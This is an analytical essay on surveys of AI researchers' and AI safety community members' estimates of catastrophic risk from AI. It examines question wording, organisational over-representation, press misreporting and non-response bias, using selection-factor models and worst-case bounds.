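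The paper also mentions the "surprisingly popular" rule, proposed by Prelec and colleagues, which picks the answer that more people chose than the crowd predicted. It can outperform a majority vote on factual questions that only a well-informed minority can answer, but results for predictions about the future are more mixed. The rule would give some support to the statement on the Industrial Revolution, since agreement was 16 points higher than predicted. It gives no guidance on catastrophe, where the difference was one point.

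The predictions are more useful as evidence about what respondents thought they could say in front of their colleagues. In mid-2022, respondents expected, on average, that more than a third of the field would consider an AI catastrophe plausible, so they did not regard that belief as fringe. These expectations matter for interpreting respondents' own answers, because Michael and colleagues think that agreeing or disagreeing with such statements was partly a way of signalling where one stands in a known debate. They also note that opinions may have changed since the survey closed, given the release of systems such as GPT-4.

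### How the press reported the result

News coverage applied the result to a much larger group. IFLScience's *A Third of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause Catastrophic Outcomes* (2022) describes the respondents as scientists and researchers working in artificial intelligence. The article mentions the publication rule, but a reader who saw only the headline would not learn that the survey covered a single branch of AI or that about 5% of its target population took part.

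Other outlets went further. *Survey articles*, a list of coverage kept by one of the survey's authors, includes a *New Scientist* piece about a third of "scientists working on AI" and a *Times* piece saying that a third of scientists "fear judgment day from robots". *New Scientist* and IFLScience mainly misdescribed who was surveyed, since "could cause" is a fair paraphrase of "plausible". *The Times* also misreported the respondents' opinion, because a researcher can weakly agree that a disaster is plausible without fearing it.

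## Surveys of people at AI safety organisations

Machine-learning and NLP authors qualify for a survey by publishing papers, whatever they think about catastrophe. Most people at AI safety organisations have taken the risk seriously enough to make a career of it, so their higher estimates are unsurprising. They are still worth asking because many have spent far longer on the question than a typical author has. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. (P(doom) is an informal term for someone's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) This could be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

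No set of conferences defines the AI safety community, so anyone surveying it has to decide which organisations and which of their people to include. Three surveys, in 2020, 2021 and 2026, used different criteria.

### Who chose the respondents

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. Their list covered at least a dozen organisations. Some focused on existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Others had much broader interests, such as Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal, and the Partnership on AI. They also invited independent researchers whom people at these organisations had recommended.

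Within each organisation, the team looked for people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. This is a sensible way to avoid counting one influential person's opinion many times, but it may also exclude people who looked at the subject briefly and decided it wasn't worth more of their time. One of the organisers later made a similar point about screening respondents for expertise, warning that people who have thought about a risk scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously.

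Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the 2021 survey alone. In May of that year, he sent two questions to about 117 people, of whom 44 (38%) replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked a representative at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to forward the survey to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them.

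The representatives therefore decided who counted. FHI's representative included people in doubtful cases, and thought that five to eight of the recipients might not belong. OpenAI's representative posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members, told them to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many fitted it. The response rate is therefore uncertain. It was 44% if 100 eligible people saw the survey, and 34% if 130 did. None of the respondents named DeepMind as their employer, although 17 of the 44 named no employer.

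In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small event for leaders in the field. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) The published results cover 59 attendees who answered and let the organisers share their answers. Without the number who declined, one can't calculate a response rate. The organisers acknowledge that asking for consent introduced a bias on top of the selection of attendees.

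### Estimates in the three surveys

The table gives the main results. "Value of the future" means how good the future turns out to be compared with how good it could have been.

| Survey | Invited | Replies | Event whose probability respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 135 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | About 117 | 44 | Drastic loss of the future's value because humanity did too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
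| May 2021 | About 117 | 44 | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | Unknown | 59 published | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The 2026 question did not mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of the total risk from all causes. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the after-effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Most attendees probably still had AI in mind, given what they work on.

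Respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the 2026 answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 people answered 70% or more. In 2021, one respondent answered 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. Even so, respondents as a group gave clearly higher answers than machine-learning authors. The lowest answer in the 2026 survey was 5%, the same as the median on the most common version of ESPAI's extinction question in 2023.

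The 2020 team also asked how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe was within 50 years, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 12%. When respondents imagined that effective altruists and two related communities did no further work on AI safety and governance, the median for a catastrophe at any time rose from 10% to 25%, and the mean from 23% to 32%. Respondents apparently thought that their community's work would prevent a good part of the risk. People doing that work would naturally believe this, though they might be right.

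Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know which kind of catastrophe people expected. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios, plus a sixth option for anything else. The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for the sixth option was 20%. But respondents disagreed sharply, and each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (complete certainty).

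The team published only a shortened version of these results. The overall estimates of 10% and 23% became public when one of the organisers mentioned them in a forum discussion of Bensinger's survey. The three organisers had promised respondents that nobody else would see their individual answers. This probably encouraged candour, but it prevents outsiders from checking the analysis. Bensinger published an anonymised spreadsheet, so readers can see how much each group contributed to his averages.

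### How much one organisation can matter

Before releasing his results, Bensinger invited people to guess them. The discussion under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* (2021) includes a breakdown by employer. On the question about too little safety research, the five respondents who named MIRI averaged 70%. The 22 who named another employer averaged about 18.7%. Together, the 27 averaged

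(5 × 70 + 22 × 18.7) / 27 ≈ 28%.

Five people therefore raised the mean by more than nine percentage points. By comparison, adding five answers that averaged 70% to the 1,321 answers on ESPAI's most common extinction question in 2023 would raise its mean by only about 0.2 points.

MIRI staff were slightly over-represented among the respondents who named an employer. They made up 5 of 27 (19%), compared with 17 of the roughly 117 people invited (15%). Excluding MIRI lowers the mean by about nine points, to 18.7%. Weighting MIRI by its share of the invitations gives a mean of about 26%, so over-representation accounts for only two of the nine points. The rest comes from having invited MIRI at all.

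The mean for "AI safety researchers" also depended on how many MIRI staff replied, so it could have moved by several points without anyone changing their mind. If only two had replied, with the same average answer, the mean would have been 23%, and if all 17 had, it would have been 41%.

The median can also change with who is in the sample. It was 20% for all 44 respondents, but 10% for those who named an employer other than MIRI. The MIRI respondents alone don't explain this difference, because the 17 people who named no employer also gave fairly high answers. Those 17 must have averaged about 33%, since the mean for the whole sample was about 30%.

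Some of the 17 people in this group may have worked at MIRI. If the rest had the same average as the 22 people at named organisations, about five would have to be MIRI staff to bring the group's average up to 33%. That would mean ten of MIRI's 17 researchers had replied, which is high but possible. Alternatively, people elsewhere who gave high estimates may have preferred not to link their employer to those estimates. In that case, 18.7% is too low a figure for people outside MIRI.

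How much weight MIRI should get depends on the target population. For the people Bensinger invited, the obvious weight is MIRI's share of the invitations. For a broader population in which MIRI staff made up 3%, the same group averages would give a mean of about 20%. But that assumes the additional people would answer like the 22, and they could well have different views.

A reader who tried to predict the results expected the survey to give MIRI too much weight. He guessed that its staff would be about a quarter of respondents, and wrote that he gave its judgement less than a quarter of the total weight. By this standard, MIRI's 19% share of the people who named an employer may have been acceptable. His forecast of the mean, 14%, was too low mainly because he underestimated both groups, expecting 40% from MIRI and 7% from everyone else.

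In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his survey question about safety research. Among respondents who named one of these organisations and described themselves as technical safety or strategy researchers, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a chance above 10%. He published this as evidence against his original claim. The evidence is fairly weak, because the margin of error is about 22 points, but it does count against the suspicion that he designed the survey to confirm what he already thought.

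### Why the 2020 and 2021 surveys differ

People at MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy received both surveys, nine months apart. The 2020 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for existential catastrophe from AI, but the 2021 respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40% for a catastrophe from AI systems not doing what people intended. The people who ran the surveys discussed this difference with readers when Bensinger's results came out.

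The 2020 estimates should have been higher than those of 2021, because the 2020 question was broader, but they were lower. The 2020 survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, including wars made worse by AI and deliberate misuse. Bensinger's question left out cases in which AI systems did exactly what a malicious user wanted. When Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had occurred, the median respondent put half of the probability on three scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. As a rough guide, halving the 2020 mean of 23% gives about 12% for those scenarios, which is even further from the 40% of 2021.

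MIRI's larger share of respondents in 2021 explains part of the gap. Only one of the 43 people who named an affiliation in 2020 worked there, compared with five of 27 in 2021. On the 2021 question about AI systems' behaviour, MIRI staff averaged 80% and people at other named organisations 27.8%, so the 27 averaged about 37%. If MIRI's share had been the same as in 2020, they would have averaged 29%. The two means would then differ by six points, or considerably more after adjusting for the 2020 question's broader definition.

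The other organisations differed too. The 2021 survey added OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 survey included many small groups and several for which advanced AI was not the main concern. Bensinger thought these differences might matter even more than MIRI's share. This is plausible for the groups that only the 2020 team invited, but OpenAI can't be the reason the 2021 figures were higher, because its staff averaged about 21% on the question about AI systems' behaviour, which pulled the overall mean down.

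Differences in the questions may have had a large effect. One of the 2020 organisers thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases should mean much the same. He also suspected that some of his respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the survey's definition. Another reader wondered whether people who gave very high answers in 2021 had misread the questions and estimated how bad things would be if alignment failed, instead of how likely it was to fail with drastic results. Someone pointed out in a reply under Bensinger's results that at least one person in the field held such a high estimate, so those answers may not have come from misreading.

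The surveys also differed in how people could answer. Bensinger let people write in any probability, while the 2020 team offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. They had a good reason for this, since people find very small probabilities hard to express. But a respondent with no firm number in mind may take such a list as a hint that sensible answers are low.

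Bensinger said the debate that prompted his survey might have influenced the answers. He decided to run the survey after criticising a low estimate of AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many of the people he invited probably read. Anyone who had followed the exchange had recently seen high numbers and might have adjusted their own answer towards them, an effect called anchoring.

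Respondents to the 2021 survey may also have known that the person running it worked at MIRI and put a high probability on catastrophe. Some gave him their names, which he removed before publishing the data. People tend to avoid answers they expect the questioner to dislike, so knowing his views could have pushed their estimates up. Social pressure may have held the 2020 estimates down. One person who took that survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% when he expected respected colleagues to give 10%. He gave his real estimate anyway, but others in his position might not have.

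Different people may also have chosen to reply. The 2021 survey was quicker to answer because it had only two questions, so it may have drawn replies from people with little interest in surveys, who aren't obviously more worried than others. But its lower response rate left more room for self-selection. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates wrote many more substantive comments than people with low ones, so they may also have been more eager to take part.

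Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point gap between the two means. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 24 points in the 2026 survey. If it was similar in 2020 and 2021, the margin of error on the gap would be about nine points. But when MIRI is given the same share of both samples, the gap shrinks to six points, which could easily be due to chance.

The difference in medians is harder to dismiss. People who named an employer other than MIRI had a median of 26% on the 2021 question about AI systems' behaviour, well above the 2020 median of 10%. I think the answer list and the wording are the most likely remaining causes, because they affected every respondent, whereas only some had followed the forum debate. Nobody has measured either effect. A future survey could measure the list's effect by giving the list to half of its respondents and letting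 the other half write in a number.

### Memos and invitations in the 2026 survey

Before the 2026 summit, attendees could read memos by other participants, and several widely read ones argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power. When asked which risks deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 survey respondents wanted more for AI-enabled human takeover. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the risk that AI systems themselves take over.

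A critic objected that this was an echo chamber. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, directed them to memos by prominent members of the same group, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among leaders of the field. He also thought the question was confusing, because some people may have wanted more money for everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt obliged to mark something down.

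One of the organisers accepted that some people had answered after reading the memos and the agenda, which included talks on human takeover, but he thought the influence was small. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. The survey also grew partly out of existing disagreements about how the community spent its resources, so many attendees would already have had an opinion. He thought it likely that many had filled in the survey before looking at the memos, though he did not have full data.

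The memos probably did not create the majority in favour of more work on human takeover. They would have had to persuade at least 14 of the 43 supporters for the view to have been a minority one beforehand. They could still have made it look more popular than it was. If the organisers recorded when each person replied, they could check by comparing answers given before and after the memos appeared.

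This objection matters little for the 25% median for extinction or disempowerment, because the memos were about priorities. The complaint about invitations is more relevant to that figure. Another commenter named five groups with distinct views on AI risk, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented.

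Inviting a few more people from one of these groups would have changed the mean noticeably. Adding six people who averaged 80% to the 59 would have raised it from 34% to 38%, and adding six sceptics who averaged 5% instead would have lowered it to 31%. The critic guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that the group leaned towards a particular set of views, and considered this fair for an event about existential risk.

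## Non-response and how far it could move the figures

Critics of ESPAI often conflate the complaint that respondents skipped the questions about extinction with the complaint that people who dismiss the risk never took the survey. AI Impacts can largely refute the first with its own data, at least for 2023. The second is much harder to settle, because people who didn't take the survey left no answers to check.

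### Skipped questions and early departures

Of the 738 respondents to the 2022 ESPAI, 149 answered one version of the extinction question and 162 answered the other. Most of the rest never saw either version, because participants received random subsets of the questions (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

Random assignment doesn't explain all the missing answers in 2022, because 27% of respondents left before the end. The question on long-run outcomes was meant for all 738 respondents, but only 559 answered it, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among all 738 would be 36% if the other 179 would all have given less than 10%, and 61% if they would all have given 10% or more. In 2023, only 74 people didn't answer, and the same calculation gives a range of 37% to 40% around the published 38%.

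In principle, the entire fall from 48% to 38% between the two rounds could be due to people leaving the 2022 survey early, but only if nearly all of them were unworried, which is unlikely.

For 2023, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% of respondents who didn't finish the survey were the least concerned of all, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

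Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire, 492 (15%) closed it without answering anything. They could look at three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts thinks that many of them left before reaching that page, and that their leaving could therefore have caused little bias.

The headline claim that most researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome is less secure against non-response than most of the results. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least that chance. If all 492 people who looked at the survey and left would have given less than 5%, the share would be 49%.

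### The case against the sample

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the 2023 ESPAI results, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk. These researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did. The reader added that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%, four times what ESPAI achieved.

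Grace and colleagues compare ESPAI's 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median rate of 26%. In that analysis, surveys sent to more people tended to have lower rates, and the expected rate for one sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI's rate is therefore fairly ordinary, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large bias.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes three researchers about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many reflected the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom, and he objected to being asked to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the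 invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

Only Dietterich's reason for declining is clearly connected with opinions about AI risk. If many researchers declined for the same reason and would have given low probabilities, the published figures are too high. Mitchell's reason could apply to anyone who gets a lot of email. She suspected that it would leave the survey with more junior people, but seniority made little difference to the risk estimates in 2023, so this wouldn't bias them much. Some critics of the subject, such as van Erven, did answer. Three people are too few to show how common any of these reactions was.

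Scientific American also reports suspicion of AI Impacts because it has received funding from effective altruist organisations that worry about AI. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce non-response bias and then introduce the same bias for a funder's sake. This is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but the funding could still affect the results if it makes sceptical researchers less willing to take the survey.

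### AI Impacts' measures and tests

AI Impacts tries to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have worked out that the survey covered risk.

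In 2022, Grace tested whether affiliations mattered by sending small batches of invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. All the combinations had response rates of 8–9%. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation too. A more basic problem is that the trial counted replies without comparing their answers. A MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics, which would change the survey's results without changing the response rate.

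AI Impacts also tried to get replies from people with no particular interest in the subject. Before the main mailing in 2023, it offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The response rate was substantially higher in the group offered money, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 for a survey it estimated would take about 16 minutes. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

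Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the forum discussion that if people take a survey largely for the money, their opinions have less influence on whether they take part. Payment can introduce other imbalances, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large company. It also doesn't help with people who would refuse any amount AI Impacts is likely to offer.

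Roughly half of the respondents replied to the first email, and the rest replied only after reminders. AI Impacts could also test for non-response bias by comparing the two groups' answers. If those who needed reminders were less worried, the people who never replied would probably be less worried still. If the two groups gave similar answers, that would be mildly reassuring, but people who reply after a third reminder may still differ from those who never reply.

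AI Impacts is somewhat reassured by how few people left the survey after starting it. If the prospect of questions about extinction had kept many people away, we would expect more of those who did start to leave when the questions appeared. This argument has some force, but people who have spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 for finishing it have a good reason to continue even if the questions annoy them. Someone who has only just read the invitation doesn't have that reason. The argument would also cast doubt on the 2022 round, in which more than a quarter of respondents left early.

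### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference apart from the shortage of industry researchers. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

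These imbalances matter only if the groups hold different views. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. More replies from this group would therefore barely change the overall figure. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were about a tenth of those invited. Even if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give a high estimate, correcting their share of the sample would lower the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

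AI Impacts argues that the published risk is too low because too few people from Asia responded. In 2023, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. The correction probably does go in the direction AI Impacts suggests, but it would be small. According to the paper, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, but many people who studied in China or India now work elsewhere. About 39% of the respondents who gave a usable forecast for human-level AI had studied in Asia. If everyone who studied in Asia was also 84% as likely to respond as the average, their true share would be about 46%, and a ten-point difference in opinion would raise the overall figure by less than one point.

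Neither reweighting nor comparing demographic groups can account for a difference in concern between respondents and non-respondents within the same group. Grace and colleagues found that most of the traits they checked had no significant association with respondents' views about human-level AI. An unrepresentative mix of those traits would therefore distort the results little, but for the same reason a representative mix is weak evidence that the sample's opinions are representative.

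### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts thinks members of the AI safety community were probably more likely to take part, and it treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on their share of respondents.

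Suppose, as the worst case, that everyone in this group gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Removing them all would lower the share of respondents giving at least 5% from 58% to 53%, and the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 31%. Enthusiasts for the subject could therefore have raised these figures by several points, but they can't explain the median of 5%.

The most persuasive of AI Impacts' tests is the one based on respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole. People who had barely thought about AI risk are unlikely to have answered the survey because they were worried about it.

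The test does not detect people who refuse because they find the subject silly. A researcher who dismissed the idea of AI causing human extinction in a few seconds and never returned to it would count as having thought very little about it. If such people avoid the survey, the respondents in this category are only those who were willing to consider the question. The vague invitation limits this problem because people can't refuse over a subject they don't know about, but it doesn't help with those who opened the survey and left, or who remembered an earlier round.

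For respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, the median was 9%. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of this group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% is probably a mistake. The two percentages together imply about 1,000 people, but only about 1,030 in the whole survey gave 10% or more. That would leave almost nobody who gave 10% or more among the roughly 970 respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount.

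In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to say why they didn't want to take part, and only 12 used it. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent harm from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace writes that this would suggest about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but she thinks that unlikely. The 12 were certainly not a random sample of non-respondents, but even if they had been, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

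### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, one can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the true share could have. Let *f* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who hold some opinion. Respondents who hold it make up *fp* of everyone invited. Non-respondents make up 1 − *f*, and anywhere from none to all of them may hold it too, so

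*fp* ≤ true share ≤ *fp* + 1 − *f*.

The 2023 ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, and 58% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% likely. Depending on the views of those who didn't respond, the true share is between 9% and 94%. About 5% of the target population took part in the NLP survey, so the true share for its 36% figure is between 2% and 97%.

The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *f*, where *f* is the response rate, so a larger mailing list doesn't narrow them. Even at a response rate of 60%, which is acceptable to a medical journal, the bounds around 58% would be 35% and 75%. AI Impacts would need replies from more than 86% of the people it invited to prove that a majority of them held this opinion.

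Bounds this wide allow for a large bias but don't make one likely. The true share would be 9% only if none of the 15,681 people who received the 2023 invitation and didn't respond would have put the chance at 5% or more, which is implausible. A useful estimate needs an assumption about how much non-respondents differ from respondents.

### The selection factor

The simplest such assumption is that people who hold a given opinion are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't, where *k* is the selection factor. In the hypothetical field where 20% of concerned researchers and 10% of the others replied, *k* was 2.

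If *t* is the true share of concerned researchers, their replies are proportional to *kt* and everyone else's are proportional to 1 − *t*. The share among respondents is then *p* = *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the selection factor was 1.5, the true share is 0.38 / (0.38 + 1.5 × 0.62), or 29%. The table applies the formula to four published results. A factor below 1 means that concerned people were less likely to respond, and 0.67 represents selection as strong as 1.5 but in the opposite direction.

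| Published result | *k* = 0.67 | *k* = 1 (as published) | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023: at least 5% for an extremely bad outcome | 67% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 32% |
| ESPAI 2023: at least 10% for an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| ESPAI 2024: at least 10% for extinction or disempowerment | 61% | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| NLP survey 2022: AI catastrophe plausible this century | 46% | 36% | 27% | 22% | 16% |

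Claims about majorities and medians are the easiest to overturn. A selection factor of about 1.4 would bring the 58% down to half, and anything higher would put the true median for an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so a factor of 1.04 would bring that share down to half. But the finding that a substantial minority of researchers put the risk at 10% or more holds even with a factor of 3, which would reduce the share to 17% from the 2023 figure and to 26% from the 2024 one.

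The response rate does not appear in the formula, so a selection factor of 1.5 gives the same correction for a survey with a 4% response rate as for one with 60%. But the response rate limits how large the factor can be. With a 60% response rate and a published share of 38%, the factor can be at most about 2, because at that factor every concerned researcher would have replied. At ESPAI's 15% response rate, it could be as high as 10.

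### Meng's identity

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published another way to describe the same error. As *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains, it uses the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that answer. With *ρ* for this correlation, *σ* for the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population and *f* for the fraction of the population in the sample,

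sample mean − population mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

This holds exactly for any sample. If everyone is equally likely to respond, *ρ* is zero on average and the error is due only to chance. For a yes-or-no opinion, the mean is the share of people who hold it, and *σ* is close to 0.5 unless the opinion is very rare or very common.

Even a small correlation between people's views and whether they respond can make a survey much less accurate when the sample is a small part of the population. Polls before the 2016 US presidential election recorded the voting intentions of about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and being in the data was about −0.005. As a result, the polls estimated his share of the vote no more accurately than a random sample of about 400 people who all answered truthfully.

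This effective sample size is *f* / ((1 − *f*)*ρ*²). For the election, it is (0.01/0.99) / 0.005², or about 404. Nobody knows the correlation for surveys about AI risk, but if it were 0.05, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI would be as informative as about 71 people drawn at random, and the 327 in the NLP survey as informative as about 22. The error would be roughly six percentage points for ESPAI and nine or ten for the NLP survey.

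The same formula gives an effective sample of only 17 for the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, although it had more respondents than ESPAI. This would support AI Impacts' view that its own survey is better only if the correlation were the same in both surveys. If the selection factor is the same instead, the correlation is smaller at the lower response rate, and the two surveys have the same bias. For example, a factor of 1.5 on a published share of 38% corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 at a 15% response rate and 0.04 at a 4% rate.

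*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) points out that this approach treats every recorded answer as correct and applies only to estimates of a population's average at one point in time. Both limits matter for ESPAI. Its answers change with the wording of a question, and no adjustment for non-response can fix that. A biased survey can still be useful for measuring change, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) argues for a very large COVID-19 survey that ran on Facebook.

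Between 2023 and 2024, the share of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from about 46.5% to 51%. If the selection factor was 1.5 in both years, the true share rose from about 37% to 41%, nearly the same increase. But the factor may have changed when the response rate fell.

### Which selection factors are believable

In the forum discussion, Christiano called a factor of 3 implausibly large and said he would be surprised even by 2. He thought 1.5 in either direction was more realistic, so a published 40% might really be 30% or 50%. He thought this mainly because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI, which gave worried people no obvious reason to reply far more often than others. He also mentioned the "piranha problem", the argument that one outcome can't have many large and independent causes. If opinions about risk could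 double someone's chance of replying, many other opinions presumably could too, and researchers' behaviour would be far easier to predict than it is.

The response rates implied by each factor make his argument look stronger. If the factor were 1.5, the 2023 figure of 38% would mean that about 20% of concerned researchers replied, compared with 13% of the others. If it were 3, the rates would be 34% and 11%, and it is hard to see how a vague email could produce a gap that large.

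Christiano partly based his figure of 1.5 on differences between demographic groups, and one of these may be larger than he thought. The share of industry researchers among respondents was 61% of their share among non-respondents. If they made up 30% of the non-respondents, academics were nearly 1.8 times as likely as industry researchers to reply. But working in industry affects how much someone values $50 and whether their employer lets them talk about AI. An opinion about extinction is less directly connected to answering an email, so it probably has a smaller effect on who replies.

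Surveys on other subjects offer a rough comparison, because people can check them against official records. In the 2016 election data, the correlation of −0.005 means that Trump supporters were about 10% less likely than other voters to be in the sample, a factor of 0.9. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys overestimated uptake by at least ten percentage points, although both took steps to reduce selection bias. An error of that size requires a factor of about 1.5 or more if selection is the only cause, but some of it may have other causes, such as people misreporting whether they were vaccinated.

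These cases suggest that a factor of 1.5 can arise even when a survey doesn't obviously appeal to one side, but they don't show that ESPAI's factor is that high. Vaccination may well correlate with trust in institutions, which makes people more willing to answer official surveys. Concern about AI has no equally clear link with willingness to answer emails from AI Impacts.

The two sources of bias that AI Impacts acknowledges can also be used to estimate the effect of non-response. This estimate assumes that people especially interested in the subject were twice as likely to reply as others, and that all of them gave high estimates. It also assumes that 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions and would all have given low estimates, and that everyone else who didn't reply resembled the respondents. Under these assumptions, the share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely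 bad outcome would fall from 58% to about 51%, and the share giving at least 10% from 38% to about 32%. In both cases, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.3.

That estimate is fairly pessimistic about the known sources of bias, but it ignores unknown ones, and the 10% comes from only 12 answers. If 17% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, matching the two of 12 people who gave that reason, this alone would lower the 58% to about 50%. A range of roughly 1 to 1.5 seems reasonable for ESPAI, though values slightly below 1 are also possible. On that basis, about 30% to 40% of the researchers invited in 2023 would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and it is uncertain whether most would have given it at least 5%.

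A wider range is appropriate for the NLP survey, because concern about AI could have influenced both who saw the open call and who took part. A factor of 2 is easier to believe there than for ESPAI, even though the NLP survey covered a broader subject. With that factor, the true share who considered an AI catastrophe plausible would be 22%.

A survey team could measure the selection factor by trying much harder to get answers from a small number of non-respondents. The critic on the forum proposed inviting only 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate, which the critic found hard to believe. Even if the higher payment doubled the response rate to 30%, the worst-case bounds would still be 70 percentage points apart.

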